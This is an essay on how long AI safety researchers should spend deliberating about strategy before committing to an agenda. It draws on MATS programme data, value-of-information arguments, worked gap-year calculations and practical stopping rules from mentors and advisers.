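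These exercises test whether someone understands the danger, which is only part of choosing a project. One reader replied with a threat model a few lines long, which said that if people build something that is smarter than any human, pursues goals, learns from experience and is easy to copy, they will lose control of their future. The reader could usually explain this to anyone with a rough grasp of evolutionary biology or colonial history, so would pass the third exercise easily. But the main recommendation drawn from it was not to build such a thing, which does little to help a researcher choose between interpretability and evaluations.

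### What happened at MATS

In summer 2023, MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, graded its participants' written reasoning about strategy. Each participant had to submit a threat model, a theory of change and a project plan. The average grade was 74 out of 100, and participants tended to lose the most points on the threat model and theory of change. MATS concluded that they were much better at writing concrete plans than at explaining how their research would help.

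Low grades don't necessarily mean the participants thought too little. Some neglected the assignment because they already had funding or did not intend to apply for the programme's extension, and some mentors told participants to put their research first.

By the following winter, the difference between the sections had almost disappeared. The median scores were 75 percent for the threat model (15 out of 20) and 80 percent for both the theory of change and the planned activities (32 out of 40 each). MATS had added weekly strategy discussions, redesigned the assignment around a grant application and run workshops on how to write one. Participants may have become better at strategy, or only at writing what graders and funders wanted to read.

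A commenter who had recently helped create an AI safety strategy course had heard that MATS participants resisted the programme's strategy curriculum because they had come to do empirical research. MATS's own figures partly support this. The programme held seven weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is, and the median participant attended four. About 51 percent would have preferred fewer discussions, and another 5.7 percent would have preferred many fewer.

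But many of the complaints were about the format. One participant said that a session and its reading took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached. Another found the discussions too basic for people who already followed the subject online, and many wanted stronger facilitators. MATS decided to make the sessions opt-in, and for summer 2024 it reduced the number of weeks and chose a few core readings. Someone who wants fewer than seven sessions in a ten-week programme may still be willing to think about strategy.

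### The pressure to get on with it

The comment about MATS replied to another 2026 post, by people who were fairly new to the field and included themselves in their criticism. They said people often choose work because it seems vaguely good, without asking whether it would achieve more than the alternatives. They blamed this on haste, a preference for easy problems, and the habit of treating an organisation's popularity as a sign of its impact. For example, aspiring technical researchers say they want to work at Anthropic or Redwood Research to do the most good, when it is debatable whether they should work there, or even do technical research.

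The authors also thought too many people were trying to support others' work through training and infrastructure instead of working on AI safety directly. One reader asked why they believed this, since far more people seemed to be doing direct work. Another pointed out that the post gave no specific cases in which someone had clearly failed to think things through. The authors may be right about the people they know, but their impressions of those people are weak evidence about the field.

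Even people who want to think about strategy may feel they should hurry. *There is pressure to rush into a technical agenda*, an entry on Issa Rice's personal wiki, Issawiki, describes finding that everyone already had a technical agenda. Technical work seemed to carry extra prestige, and prominent researchers would occasionally argue about strategy in public, then give up and return to their technical work. Rice felt pressure to settle the strategic questions quickly, but didn't know whether others did too.

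Rice thinks it is reasonable to spend about two years on strategic questions before choosing a technical agenda, and expects only one agenda to turn out useful. If only one will, two years could easily be worth it. Suppose a researcher has ten years and five agendas that look equally promising, of which only one will work. If she picks one at random today, she has a 20 percent chance of ten useful years, which gives her two useful years on average. If she thinks for two years first, she has eight left and breaks even if her chance of picking the right agenda has risen to 25 percent. If she had only three years, she would have one left and would need a 60 percent chance to break even. Two years of thought is also harder to justify if several agendas would help, since a poor choice would then matter less.

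### When thinking makes things worse

One reader of the newcomers' post had spent a lot of time on strategy and theories of change while entering the field, and it mainly left them stressed, confused and demotivated. They found it hard to get excited about research while constantly wondering whether it would turn out to be useless or even harmful. They had learned something and might be a better researcher for it, but thought people could definitely overdo it. So deliberation can slow down later work as well as take up time itself.

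Someone replied that many people should probably go through this anyway, because a small number of researchers have most of the impact and people who are good at strategy are probably overrepresented among them. Even if that is true, strategic thinking may not be what made them effective. Very able people may be good at both research and strategy, and few people hear about the good strategists who achieved little.

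In *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, Lewis argues that most people think too little before major decisions, but suspects that effective altruists tend to think too much. In his experience, people who deliberate too long usually find it stressful rather than interesting and enjoyable, and are at least partly aware that it isn't helping, but carry on because they are afraid to decide.

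But indecisive people are probably more likely to ask him for advice. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 70 think too little about strategy and 20 think too much. If half of the 20 ask for advice but only one in twenty of the 70 do, the adviser will hear from ten people who think too much and three or four who think too little. Someone who meets researchers at short fellowships might easily get the opposite impression. First-person accounts like Cotra's are also more likely to come from people who have agonised over their plans than from people who never questioned them.

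Some MATS participants may also have changed direction too often. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, more participants named their publication record as an obstacle to a research career than at the start. The following winter, the number fell. MATS suggests that the winter group focused more deliberately on publishable projects instead of pivoting repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish, and says this matches what it saw. If so, the summer group, which had the weaker written theories of change, may also have changed projects more.

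The researcher who spoke to the 75 fellows accepts some of the case against more deliberation, including that many people develop their best intuitions by running experiments, hitting dead ends and working closely with a good mentor. The researcher also thinks a fellowship that pressures people to publish is probably better than one that produces 30 deeply confused people and no papers, and recommends more balance instead of removing the pressure. Another commenter pointed out that some people join fellowships to learn enough to choose their work better.

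### Who is likely to make which mistake

A researcher can spend too many hours on strategy and still not have thought it through. She may worry every evening about whether interpretability matters without ever writing down the argument that it does. The researcher who spoke to the fellows describes a similar problem, struggling to make progress on the big questions and finding the attempt exhausting. A weekend spent writing out the argument would probably help such a person more than simply thinking about strategy more, which may only add to her worry, or less, which would still leave her without an argument.

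Career stage also matters, since a newcomer is more likely than a veteran to come across an important objection she hasn't heard before. But newcomers lack the experience to judge many of the arguments, so some of them would do better to finish a project first.

How much researchers should think about strategy also depends on whether they have a decision to make. In summer 2023, about a quarter of MATS participants had total control over their research direction, while another quarter picked from a list or received an assigned project. A participant whose mentor has already chosen her project probably won't improve it by thinking about strategy in week three. That thinking could still help her choose where to apply next, so she might do better to set aside a few days for it near the end of the program.

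Job security can affect whether researchers think about strategy too much or too little. Someone whose grant runs out in three months may reasonably decide that she needs a paper before she thinks about strategy. Over 60 percent of the winter participants still named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme. A researcher with a secure job and no deadline has more time to think, but nobody will stop her if the thinking becomes useless.

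People with different temperaments may also need opposite advice. One commenter had told the fellows of another programme always to understand how their work fits into a full solution, and to switch topics if part of the reasoning fails. He thought they could do this because it is fairly easy to catch up on the latest work in a subfield. This advice may help someone who has never questioned her mentor's agenda, but a researcher who already doubts every project could use it to justify constantly switching topics. He also warned that people with this attitude sometimes become cranks, and advised them to work in small steps and explain their ideas often.

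Another commenter suspected that people don't think hard about what is worth working on because they expect funders to decide for them. That would be a sensible reason to think less, since a good plan is of limited use to someone who can't get the money, colleagues or computing power to carry it out. But the commenter also suggested that funders might put more money into a direction if enough talented people wanted to work on it.

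Some funders give researchers a reason to explain their strategy. Many of the winter MATS participants reused parts of their research plans in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which approved 30 of the 42 applications for the programme's extension. But an applicant also has a reason to choose a theory of change that the fund already finds convincing, whether or not she believes it.

### Leaving strategy to specialists

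The reader who found strategic thinking demotivating suggested that not everyone needs to be a strategist, and that some people could defer to others about what to work on and concentrate on doing it well. Another reader already deferred to others, having seen when reading Karnofsky that he had thought about the subject better than they could. They also found hard thinking tiring, and would rather spend time on their job, friends and hobbies than work out a theory of change from scratch.

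Everyone has to defer to others on most questions. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests picking one important question each month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring on the rest for now. One writer, who had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer, still thought that becoming an expert on just one of the big strategic questions would take at least a career.

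Suppose a researcher would choose correctly between two agendas 60 percent of the time on her own, and a strategist would do so 75 percent of the time. Deferring to the strategist improves her odds and saves her months of work. But if twenty researchers all defer to the same strategist, there is a 25 percent chance that they are all wrong. If each decided independently, some would almost certainly choose correctly.

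*The problem of graceful deference* argues that the field made such a shared mistake by concentrating on technical research at the expense of persuading people not to build artificial general intelligence. It attributes this focus partly to deference to Yudkowsky. Others dispute that the focus was a mistake, and researchers may also have preferred technical work because it suited their skills.

A researcher who wants to defer also has to find a strategist who is right more often than she is. One interpretability researcher says that after his talks, people ask him whether interpretability will help with alignment and whether it matters if some AI companies ignore safety. He thinks they take his answers much too seriously. Experiments help him correct his mistakes about interpretability but not his mistakes about long-range strategy. Many research projects also consist of fairly easy discoveries,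 which require little of the clear thinking needed for strategy.

In his view, repeated groundbreaking research is better evidence, since a single success could be luck. But even that mainly shows that someone can pursue an ambitious goal, not that they can tell which goals will matter once AI is much more capable. He recommends asking what evidence there is that a person is good at strategy specifically. He also suggests learning several people's views well enough to argue for them before trying to reach an overall view. He thinks forming one's own view from scratch is valuable but somewhat overrated.

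In *Dangers of deference*, TsviBT (2023) argues that a person who borrows an opinion lacks the detailed reasoning behind it, so she can't use it well or update it correctly on new evidence. This is a problem even when a researcher defers to a well-chosen strategist. Suppose she studies how to monitor models' written reasoning because the strategist told her it was important. If a new model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, she may not know whether her work has become more urgent or nearly useless. She can ask the strategist again, but only if she realises that the news might matter.

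People may also defer more than they intend to. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* sets out the usual case for trusting experts, then describes how the writer took it too far and stopped thinking for themselves for a while. Another commenter argued that people who always defer will never become experts, which would leave the field with fewer strategists worth deferring to.

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by deferring to others on most questions and learning the reasoning behind the few assumptions her project depends on. A researcher who monitors models' written reasoning, for example, could use someone else's AI timelines, but she should know why she expects future models to keep writing down the reasoning that matters. She can also ask the strategist she defers to what evidence would make him abandon his view, so that she knows when to consult him again.

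## When further thought is worth its cost

A researcher eventually has to stop gathering opinions and choose, whether she defers to a strategist or forms her own view. Decision theorists calculate the value of information to decide when to stop.

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two agendas. Agenda A, on monitoring models' written reasoning, is worth 10 units if future models keep writing down the reasoning that matters, and nothing if they stop. Agenda B is worth 4 units either way. She thinks both futures are equally likely, so A has an expected value of 5 units and she would choose it. If she could learn now which future will come, she would choose A if models will keep writing down that reasoning and B if they will stop, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 units. The information is therefore worth 2 units to her.

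A forecast that is right 80 percent of the time is worth less. A has an expected value of 8 units after a favorable forecast and 2 after an unfavorable one, so she would switch to B if the forecast were unfavorable. Her expected total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 units, which makes the forecast worth 1 unit. If the forecast is right only 58 percent of the time, A still has an expected value of 4.2 units after an unfavorable forecast. She would choose A either way, so the forecast is worth nothing.

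### Good's result

She never does worse by listening in this example. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. If the possible results of an inquiry are *e*ₖ, and *U*(*a*) is the value of taking option *a*, then

Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) · maxₐ E[*U*(*a*) | *e*ₖ] ≥ maxₐ E[*U*(*a*)]

The right-hand side is the expected value of the best option given what she knows now. The left-hand side is the expected value of learning the result first and then picking the best option, averaged over the results she might get. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always ignore the result and take the option she would have taken anyway. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Frank Ramsey anticipated Good's proof in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner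 of the argument in 1931.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes the proof's assumptions. One is that an inquiry doesn't change the thing being studied. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and says it must be dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Another assumption is that the inquirer will respond sensibly to what she learns, by adjusting her confidence correctly and then choosing the option that looks best.

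Researchers who deliberate for months often get no new evidence. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes the value of outside information from the value of what a person works out by thinking. Good showed that a person should never expect free information to make her decision worse, and Skyrms shows that this also holds for thinking, as long as she regards her coming change of mind as learning. Roughly, if she imagines being 30 percent confident in agenda A next month, she has to accept now that 30 percent would be the right figure in that case. Ulysses did not meet this condition, because he expected the sirens' song to wrongly convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he arranged beforehand not to act on that belief. A researcher who writes off every project during a bad winter is in a similar position, and thinking can leave her worse off even when it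 is free.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result can also fail for people whose uncertainty doesn't fit a single probability, under the plausible existing rules for making decisions with imprecise beliefs. So someone who agrees with DiGiovanni that there is no single correct estimate of an action's consequences can't assume that another month of reading would help, even if it took no time away from other work.

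### When thinking takes time

A person who always accepted free information before choosing, and who always had more of it available, would never act. Skyrms points out that Good's proof doesn't justify this, because it compares choosing now with learning and then choosing, and this person never chooses.

Thinking also takes time that she could spend on research. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, studied someone choosing between a reward of known value and one she can learn about only through noisy observations, when waiting for each observation has a cost. If σ is the typical error of one observation, then after *j* observations the next can improve the expected reward by at most

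σ / √(2π*j*(*j* + 1))

When σ is 1 unit, the limit is 0.28 units after the first observation, 0.16 after the second, 0.12 after the third and 0.09 after the fourth. If each further observation subtracts 0.1 units from her reward, and she can take up either reward without a further deduction, she should never wait for a fifth observation, whatever the first four showed.

For a researcher, an observation might be a conversation with someone who works on the agenda she is considering. Wang and colleagues treat the errors in different observations as independent, but five people who have read the same essays will tend to make the same mistakes, so she will probably learn less from the later conversations than the formula predicts. Their proof that waiting eventually stops being worthwhile also requires one more wait to cost more than carrying out the choice. That condition isn't met if she is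 considering one more week of thought about an agenda that would take her four months to learn. She can expect to gain less from each conversation than from the one before, but she can't use the proof to work out when to stop.

Another observation helps most when two options look equally good, because almost any new information could then change the choice. Wang and colleagues found that delay was most often worthwhile when the options were hard to tell apart and waiting did fairly little harm. But more thought may help a researcher a lot if two agendas look equal because she knows little about either, and will help her little if she knows both well and neither is much better.

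### Lewis's rule

In *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, Lewis recommends going with your best guess once it is resilient enough, meaning that more thought is unlikely to change it much, even if your confidence is still low. Many people instead stop when they reach a certain level of confidence. For a choice of career, they might want to be 90 percent sure. Lewis argues that this is the wrong test because some questions will never allow that much confidence, and a person who waits for it will keep looking for the one fact that would settle the matter.

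His example compares a coin toss with tomorrow's weather. He might give both heads and rain a probability of 50 percent, but he would be far more surprised to end up 90 percent confident in heads than in rain, since a forecast could easily change his mind about the rain. It therefore makes sense to check the forecast, but not to keep thinking about the coin. How long to keep deliberating still depends on the stakes. If he had to call the toss at a major sporting event, a very slight improvement in his guess might be worth more to him than a much better idea of the weather.

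People can't easily say how much their confidence will change, but Lewis thinks they can estimate it from how much it has changed so far. Suppose a researcher's confidence in a plan moved by 16 percentage points in the first month, 8 in the second and 4 in the third, and now stands at 60 percent. If the changes keep halving, it will move by at most another 4 points in total. She would prefer the alternative only if her confidence fell by more than 10 points, so she can stop deliberating.

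Lewis draws four graphs of confidence against the amount of deliberation, which a person could measure in hours, people consulted or pages of notes. The monthly figures here are made up to match the graphs.

| Pattern | Confidence in the plan, in percent | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Settles high | 55, 75, 82, 86, 87 | Choose |
| Settles in the middle | 50, 70, 56, 62, 60 | Choose |
| Still settling | 20, 85, 35, 70, 45 | Keep thinking |
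| Never settles | 70, 40, 65, 35, 70 | Choose once the swings have clearly stopped shrinking |

Someone who waits for certainty gets the second row wrong. She keeps deliberating because she is only 60 percent sure, even though the last few months of thought have barely changed her view.

The last row is the hardest. Lewis's reason for choosing is that her guess next month will probably differ from today's, but she has no reason to expect it to be better. A commenter objected that nobody's confidence ought to behave like this. Someone at 70 percent who expects to be back at 40 within the month should lower her confidence now. The mathematics supports the objection. Skyrms shows that if a person's present confidence always equals the average of what she expects it to be after the next step, it will eventually settle, with probability one. Continued swings may mean, as Lewis replied, that she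 started out knowing little and keeps meeting strong new evidence. They may also mean that she overreacts to each argument, in which case another argument will only set off another swing.

### Two gap years

Lewis imagines being 60 percent confident that he should go to medical school, and wondering whether to take a gap year to think about it. He expects the year to change his confidence by about 0.2 on average. He describes where his confidence might end up with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. He uses Beta(3, 2), which has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Under this distribution, he has roughly a 30 percent chance of ending up below 0.5 and deciding against medicine.

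Suppose he takes the year and ends it with 0.58 confidence that medicine is the right choice. He is slightly less sure than before, but he now expects another year to change his confidence by only about 0.05, so he represents his view as Beta(55, 40). Medicine still has a 42 percent chance of being the wrong choice, but there is only a 6 percent chance that another year would change his mind. Lewis concludes that he should commit to medicine.

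This estimate of each year's value assumes that the right option yields 1 unit every year, the wrong one yields nothing, he does not switch later, and he produces nothing during a year of thought. If his confidence in medicine ends the year at *p*, he will choose medicine when *p* is above 0.5 and the alternative when it is below, so his chance of being right is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Averaged over Beta(3, 2), that chance is 0.6875, about 0.09 higher than the 0.6 he would have if he chose today.

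With 20 years to work, starting at once gives 20 × 0.6 = 12 units. Thinking for a year first gives 19 × 0.6875 ≈ 13.1 units, so the first gap year is worth taking.

The second year raises his chance of being right by only about 0.003. He has 19 years left, which would give him about 11.0 units if he started immediately and 10.5 if he took another year. He would need more than two centuries of work ahead of him for the second year to be worthwhile. He can't get the first year back, and a second would probably also leave him with the same plan and less certainty. He may still be tempted to take it because he would like to have something to show for the first.

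If a hundred people stopped at this point, about 42 would choose the wrong option. They would still have been right to stop, since very few would have discovered their mistake by thinking longer.

The value of spending the first year thinking depends heavily on how bad the wrong option is. If the wrong option yields half a unit a year instead of nothing, starting at once gives 16 units and thinking first gives 16.03, which is almost the same. Many choices between two respectable safety agendas are probably more like this. If the wrong option does a unit of harm a year, thinking first gives 7.1 units and starting at once gives 4, and the year of thought is worthwhile for anyone with at least slightly more than two years left.

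The other assumptions matter too. A researcher who can keep up half her normal output while she thinks loses less than one who stops working. If her output grows with experience, she loses more, because by starting a year late she misses the last and most productive year of her career. And if she can switch easily later, a trial of one option may teach her more than the gap year would.

### Short timelines

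The first gap year is worthwhile only if more than about 7.9 years remain (0.6875 / 0.0875). Suppose a safety researcher in the same position expects that her work could matter for only six more years, because by then advanced AI will have either taken over the research or caused the harm she hoped to prevent. She gets 3.6 units by starting now and 3.4 by thinking for a year first.

Deliberation can still be worthwhile on short timelines, but they limit how long she should spend on it. If she could get the same improvement from three months of thought, she would need only about two years of work ahead of her to justify them. In general, deliberation that improves her choice this much is worth up to about an eighth of her remaining time, or about six months if she has four years left.

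She probably doesn't know how many years she has. In this model the total value grows in proportion to the time left, so she should use the average of her estimates rather than the most likely one. Suppose she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that she has three years and a 25 percent chance that she has 25. The average is 8.5 years, so the gap year is barely worth taking, although it will probably use up a third of the time she has. If she believes, as some people do, that her work would have more influence in the short scenario, she should give that scenario more weight, and a modest increase would make the gap year not worth taking.

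High confidence is still a good reason to stop deliberating, though Lewis is right that stopping doesn't require it. Someone who is already 90 percent sure would need more than ten years left to justify a year of thought, even if it were certain to reveal the right answer. If she has only six years left, she doesn't need to estimate how resilient her confidence is.

### Deciding how long to decide

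To apply any of this, a researcher has to decide how long to deliberate, and she might spend a day deciding whether to deliberate for a week. Everyone stops this regress somewhere in daily life, and Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* asks what would make stopping rational. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the difficulty of knowing when one has thought enough "Hamlet's problem".

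In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. They defined the value of a computation, which for a person could be any further step of thought. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a version in which this value is the expected improvement in the decision if the person takes that step and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the thinking involved. The person should act when no available step has a positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same stopping rule.

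This definition of when to stop is good but hard to use. According to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), the value of a computation is generally too hard to calculate, so researchers approximate it. One common shortcut is to value each step as if thinking would stop right after it. The gap-year calculation treats each year this way.

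The shortcut can make her stop too early. One forecast that is right 58 percent of the time was worthless in the choice between agendas A and B, because bad news wouldn't have changed her mind. But if two independent forecasters of that quality both gave her bad news, A's expected value would fall to about 3.4 units and she would switch to B. Together the two forecasts are worth about 0.14 units, but if she valued them one at a time, she would never ask for the first. A researcher who finds that no single conversation could change her plan should also consider whether three or four together might.

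In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian explain why nobody should try to find the best amount of thought for each decision. Working that out also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. Instead, they propose choosing a general program that makes good decisions with the computing power available. They are writing about computers, but a person can similarly decide in advance roughly how long a certain kind of decision deserves. Lewis suggests loose bounds, such as more than an hour and less than a month, and treating anything outside them as a warning.

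The economist Herbert Simon gave an older answer, which he called satisficing. A satisficer sets a standard beforehand and deliberates until she finds an option that meets it. This avoids the regress, but only if she can reach the standard. She can probably find "a project that two people I trust think is worth a year," but she may not be able to find "a project I am 90 percent sure is the best," in which case she ends up in the endless search that Lewis warns about.

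*Defeasible Decisions* ends the regress by accepting that the top level of reasoning won't be optimal. Lewis quotes similar advice from the economist Philip Trammell, to "ponder until it no longer feels right to ponder". There is a respectable case for this approach. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish how rational a procedure is from how rational the resulting choice is. They argue that people who can't foresee the long-term effects of their actions can often respond rationally by using simple rules that leave much of that information out. But pondering may never stop feeling right to an anxious person, who would do better with a fixed limit.

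The regress also matters less at each higher level, because there is less to gain. In the gap-year example, a mistake about whether to take the first year loses about 1 unit, while a week spent thinking about it uses up about 0.01 units, so the week could easily be worthwhile. A further day spent deciding whether to spend that week could save at most the week, or about 0.01 units, which is too little to worry about.

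### Learning when to stop

One commenter on Lewis's essay argued that, when in doubt, it is better to think for too long than to stop too early, because people get better feedback about it. A researcher who thinks for a month longer than she needed to will see that her confidence hardly moved and can stop sooner next time, but if she stops a month too early, she never finds out what she would have concluded. The commenter accepted that the extra month could have been spent on other work.

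The asymmetry seems real, and it gives a researcher an extra reason to deliberate for too long occasionally. That reason is stronger the more similar decisions she has ahead of her. She may choose a new agenda only four or five times in her life, so she will have few chances to apply a lesson about how long to spend on it. In the gap-year example, the second year loses about half a unit, which is a lot to give up to learn that one's mind was already made up. A researcher could practise on smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run first, by writing down her answer after an hour and again after a day to see how often the extra time changes it.

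The feedback is also less clear than the commenter suggests, since a month of deliberation that leaves the plan unchanged may still have been a reasonable choice. People with very short timelines benefit least from the lesson, because they will face few more decisions of this size.

### Resilience for the wrong reasons

A researcher's confidence can also stop changing because she has stopped listening to people who disagree with her. Lewis notes that resilience depends on what information a person can get. His great-great-great-grandfather had no reliable weather forecasts, so his uncertainty about the next day's rain was probably much more resilient than Lewis's. A researcher who discusses her agenda only with colleagues who share it also lacks relevant information, but she could get it if she wanted to. Before she treats her confidence as resilient, she should ask whether it would change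 after a conversation with the best-informed person who thinks she is wrong.

To use Lewis's own examples, if a document about her options has grown from 10 pages to 30 and her confidence hasn't changed, another 20 pages probably won't change it. But that is evidence only about writing more pages. If talking to one employee changed her view of a job a good deal, she should probably talk to a couple more, even if the document looks stable.

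Overconfidence produces the same false stability. A person's confidence today should equal the average confidence she expects to have later. If she is 99 percent sure of a plan, she can't consistently think there is a 20 percent chance that she will be only 60 percent sure in an hour. Even if she would otherwise become 100 percent sure, the average would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, which is below 0.99. Very confident people must therefore also consider their confidence resilient, and by Lewis's rule they would stop deliberating almost at once. The rule works only for someone whose initial confidence is roughly justified. Lewis says it should apply to the confidence she would have after taking into account that sensible people disagree with her, and he doubts that her own settled view is always enough when a mistake would hurt others.

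Confidence can also keep changing for reasons unrelated to the question. Lewis describes someone who is 70 percent confident one morning, 40 percent that evening and 55 percent the next week. If she learned nothing on the first day, the 30-point drop may have come from tiredness or a discouraging email. She would then be wrong to treat her swings as low resilience and conclude that the question needs more work. She can check by writing down the reason for each change beside the number. If the reason is an argument or a fact that still seems important a few days later, the change was probably a response to evidence, and she may have more to learn. If she has left most of the reasons blank, she would do better to act on the average of her readings, 55 percent here, than on whatever figure she has when she decides.

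## Rules for deciding and committing

Few researchers will calculate what another month of thought is worth. People who advise them usually offer simpler rules for when to stop deliberating and how to stick to a choice afterwards. Nearly all of these rules rest on argument and personal experience, though a large experiment provides some evidence about one of them, tossing a coin.

### Stopping when the answer stops moving

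80,000 Hours' *How much should you research your career?* applies Lewis's rule about resilience to career choice. It advises people to identify their main uncertainties, look into them by talking to people and trying side projects, and act on their best guess once it stops changing, even if they are only 51 percent confident in it. The author was torn for years between writing and building organisations, rarely felt more than 60 percent confident in any option, and eventually chose writing while still unsure.

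This advice is meant for people stuck in endless reorientation. The article supports it only with Lewis's argument and that one decision.

Taking the rule literally can be a mistake when two options are nearly tied. Suppose a researcher's confidence that evaluations would suit her better than interpretability is 51 percent one week, 49 the next and 52 the week after. The rule implies that she should keep deliberating because her best guess keeps changing, even though her confidence has hardly moved and she has no reason to expect either option to turn out better.

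In *How much career exploration is enough?*, Lynette Bye recommends that a person choosing between career options use a spreadsheet to record each week how likely they are to take each one, with the probabilities adding up to 100 percent. If that is awkward, they can score each option from 1 to 10 and divide by the total, so that scores of 6, 3 and 1 become 60, 30 and 10 percent. They commit once several weeks have passed without new information that changes the numbers and they don't expect any soon. About once a year, they ask whether they have learned anything that might change the plan or whether a much better option has appeared, and they investigate again only if the answer to either question is yes.

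The spreadsheet takes a few minutes a week and, unlike a growing strategy document, shows when the thinking has stopped making a difference. Bye gives examples of how the numbers might settle, but no results from people who have used the spreadsheet.

The numbers can also stay flat because nothing has happened. A researcher who spends three weeks finishing a paper will probably enter the same figures each week, since she hasn't talked to anyone or tried anything. She should count only the weeks in which she did something that could have changed her mind. Her numbers may also mislead her if she records what she is likely to do instead of what she thinks is best. From the first week, someone who can't move house may record a 95 percent chance of taking the local job, and could stop exploring without having compared it with anything else.

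### How long mentors allow

Mentors in AI safety often want newcomers to start well before their rankings have settled. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he says that choosing a problem can be quick for someone who relies on a mentor or another person's agenda. He recommends relying on a mentor where possible for the first project or two, and reading only a few key papers. In *My research process*, he suggests writing a plan that estimates how long each step will take, but he typically wouldn't spend more than a few hours planning.

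A guide for newcomers to interpretability, last updated in September 2025, allows at most a month for learning the basics, followed by two to four weeks of throwaway projects that last one to five days each. After that, the newcomer takes on more ambitious work in sprints of one to two weeks, changing projects after each sprint unless the current one looks really promising. Within a project, five hours without learning anything is a reason to change the approach, and two days is a reason to consider changing the problem.

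These figures don't necessarily conflict with the two years that Rice thought reasonable, because Rice was talking about choosing an agenda and the guide is about choosing projects within one. Someone who drops an interpretability project after two weeks keeps her tools and most of what she has learned. Interpretability experiments are also unusually fast. A policy researcher who changed subject every two weeks would have little time to read the draft law and even less to find out whether anyone wanted her advice on it.

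Nanda also warns that someone who keeps switching without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. He says people who get stuck on bad projects and people who never start any need opposite advice, and that most readers probably know which group they are in.

### Trying first, judging afterwards

Once a researcher has learned what she can about an option without trying it, she may learn more by trying it than by thinking further. In *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, Lewis points out that a trial of a few months can take less time than deciding whether to commit for longer. He often advises people to commit to an option for a fixed number of months and set aside time at the end, rather than during the trial, to evaluate whether it was the right choice.

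Waiting until the end of a trial to judge whether it was the right choice should help with both reorientation and churn, because many people spend the trial agonising over whether they should be doing it. Suppose a researcher tries a new agenda for 26 weeks. She would use 26 working days if she spent one day a week asking whether she chose well, but only five if she spent a week on the question at the end, saving 21 days.

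But she may also discover a failure late. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the agenda has clearly failed by the end of the second month, and that her weekly evaluation would reveal this. By waiting, she risks wasting about four months, or 87 working days, so her expected loss is about 17 days. Judging the agenda only after the trial is still slightly better. If the chance were one in four, the expected loss would be about 22 days, and weekly evaluation would be slightly better. She can get most of the benefits of both approaches by writing down, before she starts, two or three results that would end the trial early.

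Lewis says he often recommends this rule, but he gives no evidence of how people fared with it. He says trials don't suit highly irreversible choices, and that colleagues may not be happy to rely on someone with a 40 percent chance of leaving after two months. He suggests negotiating openly with them. The person trying out the work might promise to stay for a minimum period, even if she realises earlier that it isn't for her, so that her colleagues have time to plan.

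A trial can also be too short to test the agenda. If an agenda takes four months to learn, a researcher who tries it for three will mostly find out what it is like to be a beginner. She should set the trial's length by estimating when the work would first produce something she could judge.

### A limited slot for strategy

A researcher who postpones the big strategic question still has to decide what to work on now. Nanda treats prioritising and carrying out a plan as different states of mind that people shouldn't mix. He recommends briefly checking at least once a day that the current task is the most important one, and doing a longer review at least once a week. In the review, the researcher asks what her goal is, what progress she has made, what took the most time, what blocked her and what she might be missing. Between reviews, she works on the plan without worrying about whether it is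 the best one.

Nobody has established how long the slot should be. A commenter who founded an existential risk initiative called CERI suggested that people planning a project together spend at least 5 percent of their time, or two hours of a 40-hour week, on its top-level goal and its risks. The commenter's own strategy document was still in use at CERI's strategy meetings, which is encouraging but only one case.

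A weekly slot can make reorientation worse if the researcher uses it to reconsider her whole agenda 50 times a year. She can avoid this by limiting the weekly review to choices within the project and naming in advance the events that would justify reconsidering the agenda. If she evaluates whether models can hide their reasoning, those events might include a new type of model that her methods can't test, a proof that the property she measures is irrelevant, and the loss of her only source of funding. Nate Soares gives a good test for such a list in *Dive in*, where he wants people to weigh their options so thoroughly that they have no urge to deliberate again until they meet evidence or ideas that would have changed the result.

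No list will be complete. A researcher who named three events in January might read an argument in April that undermines the entire project, and she would be foolish to ignore it because it wasn't on her list. A vague feeling that something is wrong is harder to classify, because it may be ordinary discomfort with uncertainty or an objection she can't yet put into words. She can write down what she can about it and return to it at the next review, when she may be able to name the factor she overlooked.

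### Choosing quickly, or by coin

Some decisions need little procedure. Bye's *How to Make Easy Decisions* (2022) describes careful people who spend far too much effort on choices whose outcome doesn't matter, such as which lamp to buy. They may fear regret, or may not have considered what else they could do with the time. Researchers can do the same with decisions that feel weightier, such as which of two similar models to use for a first experiment.

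Alex Lawsen's *An easy win for hard decisions* recommends a fairly quick method for choices that matter. The person deciding writes out her current reasoning in a short document, says what kind of comments she wants, and shares it with a few people who each have something particular to add. Lawsen, whose job involves helping people with difficult decisions, says much of what he contributes comes from asking questions that clarify the trade-offs. People sometimes realise while writing that they can do both options, or that they are pursuing a goal they don't really endorse.

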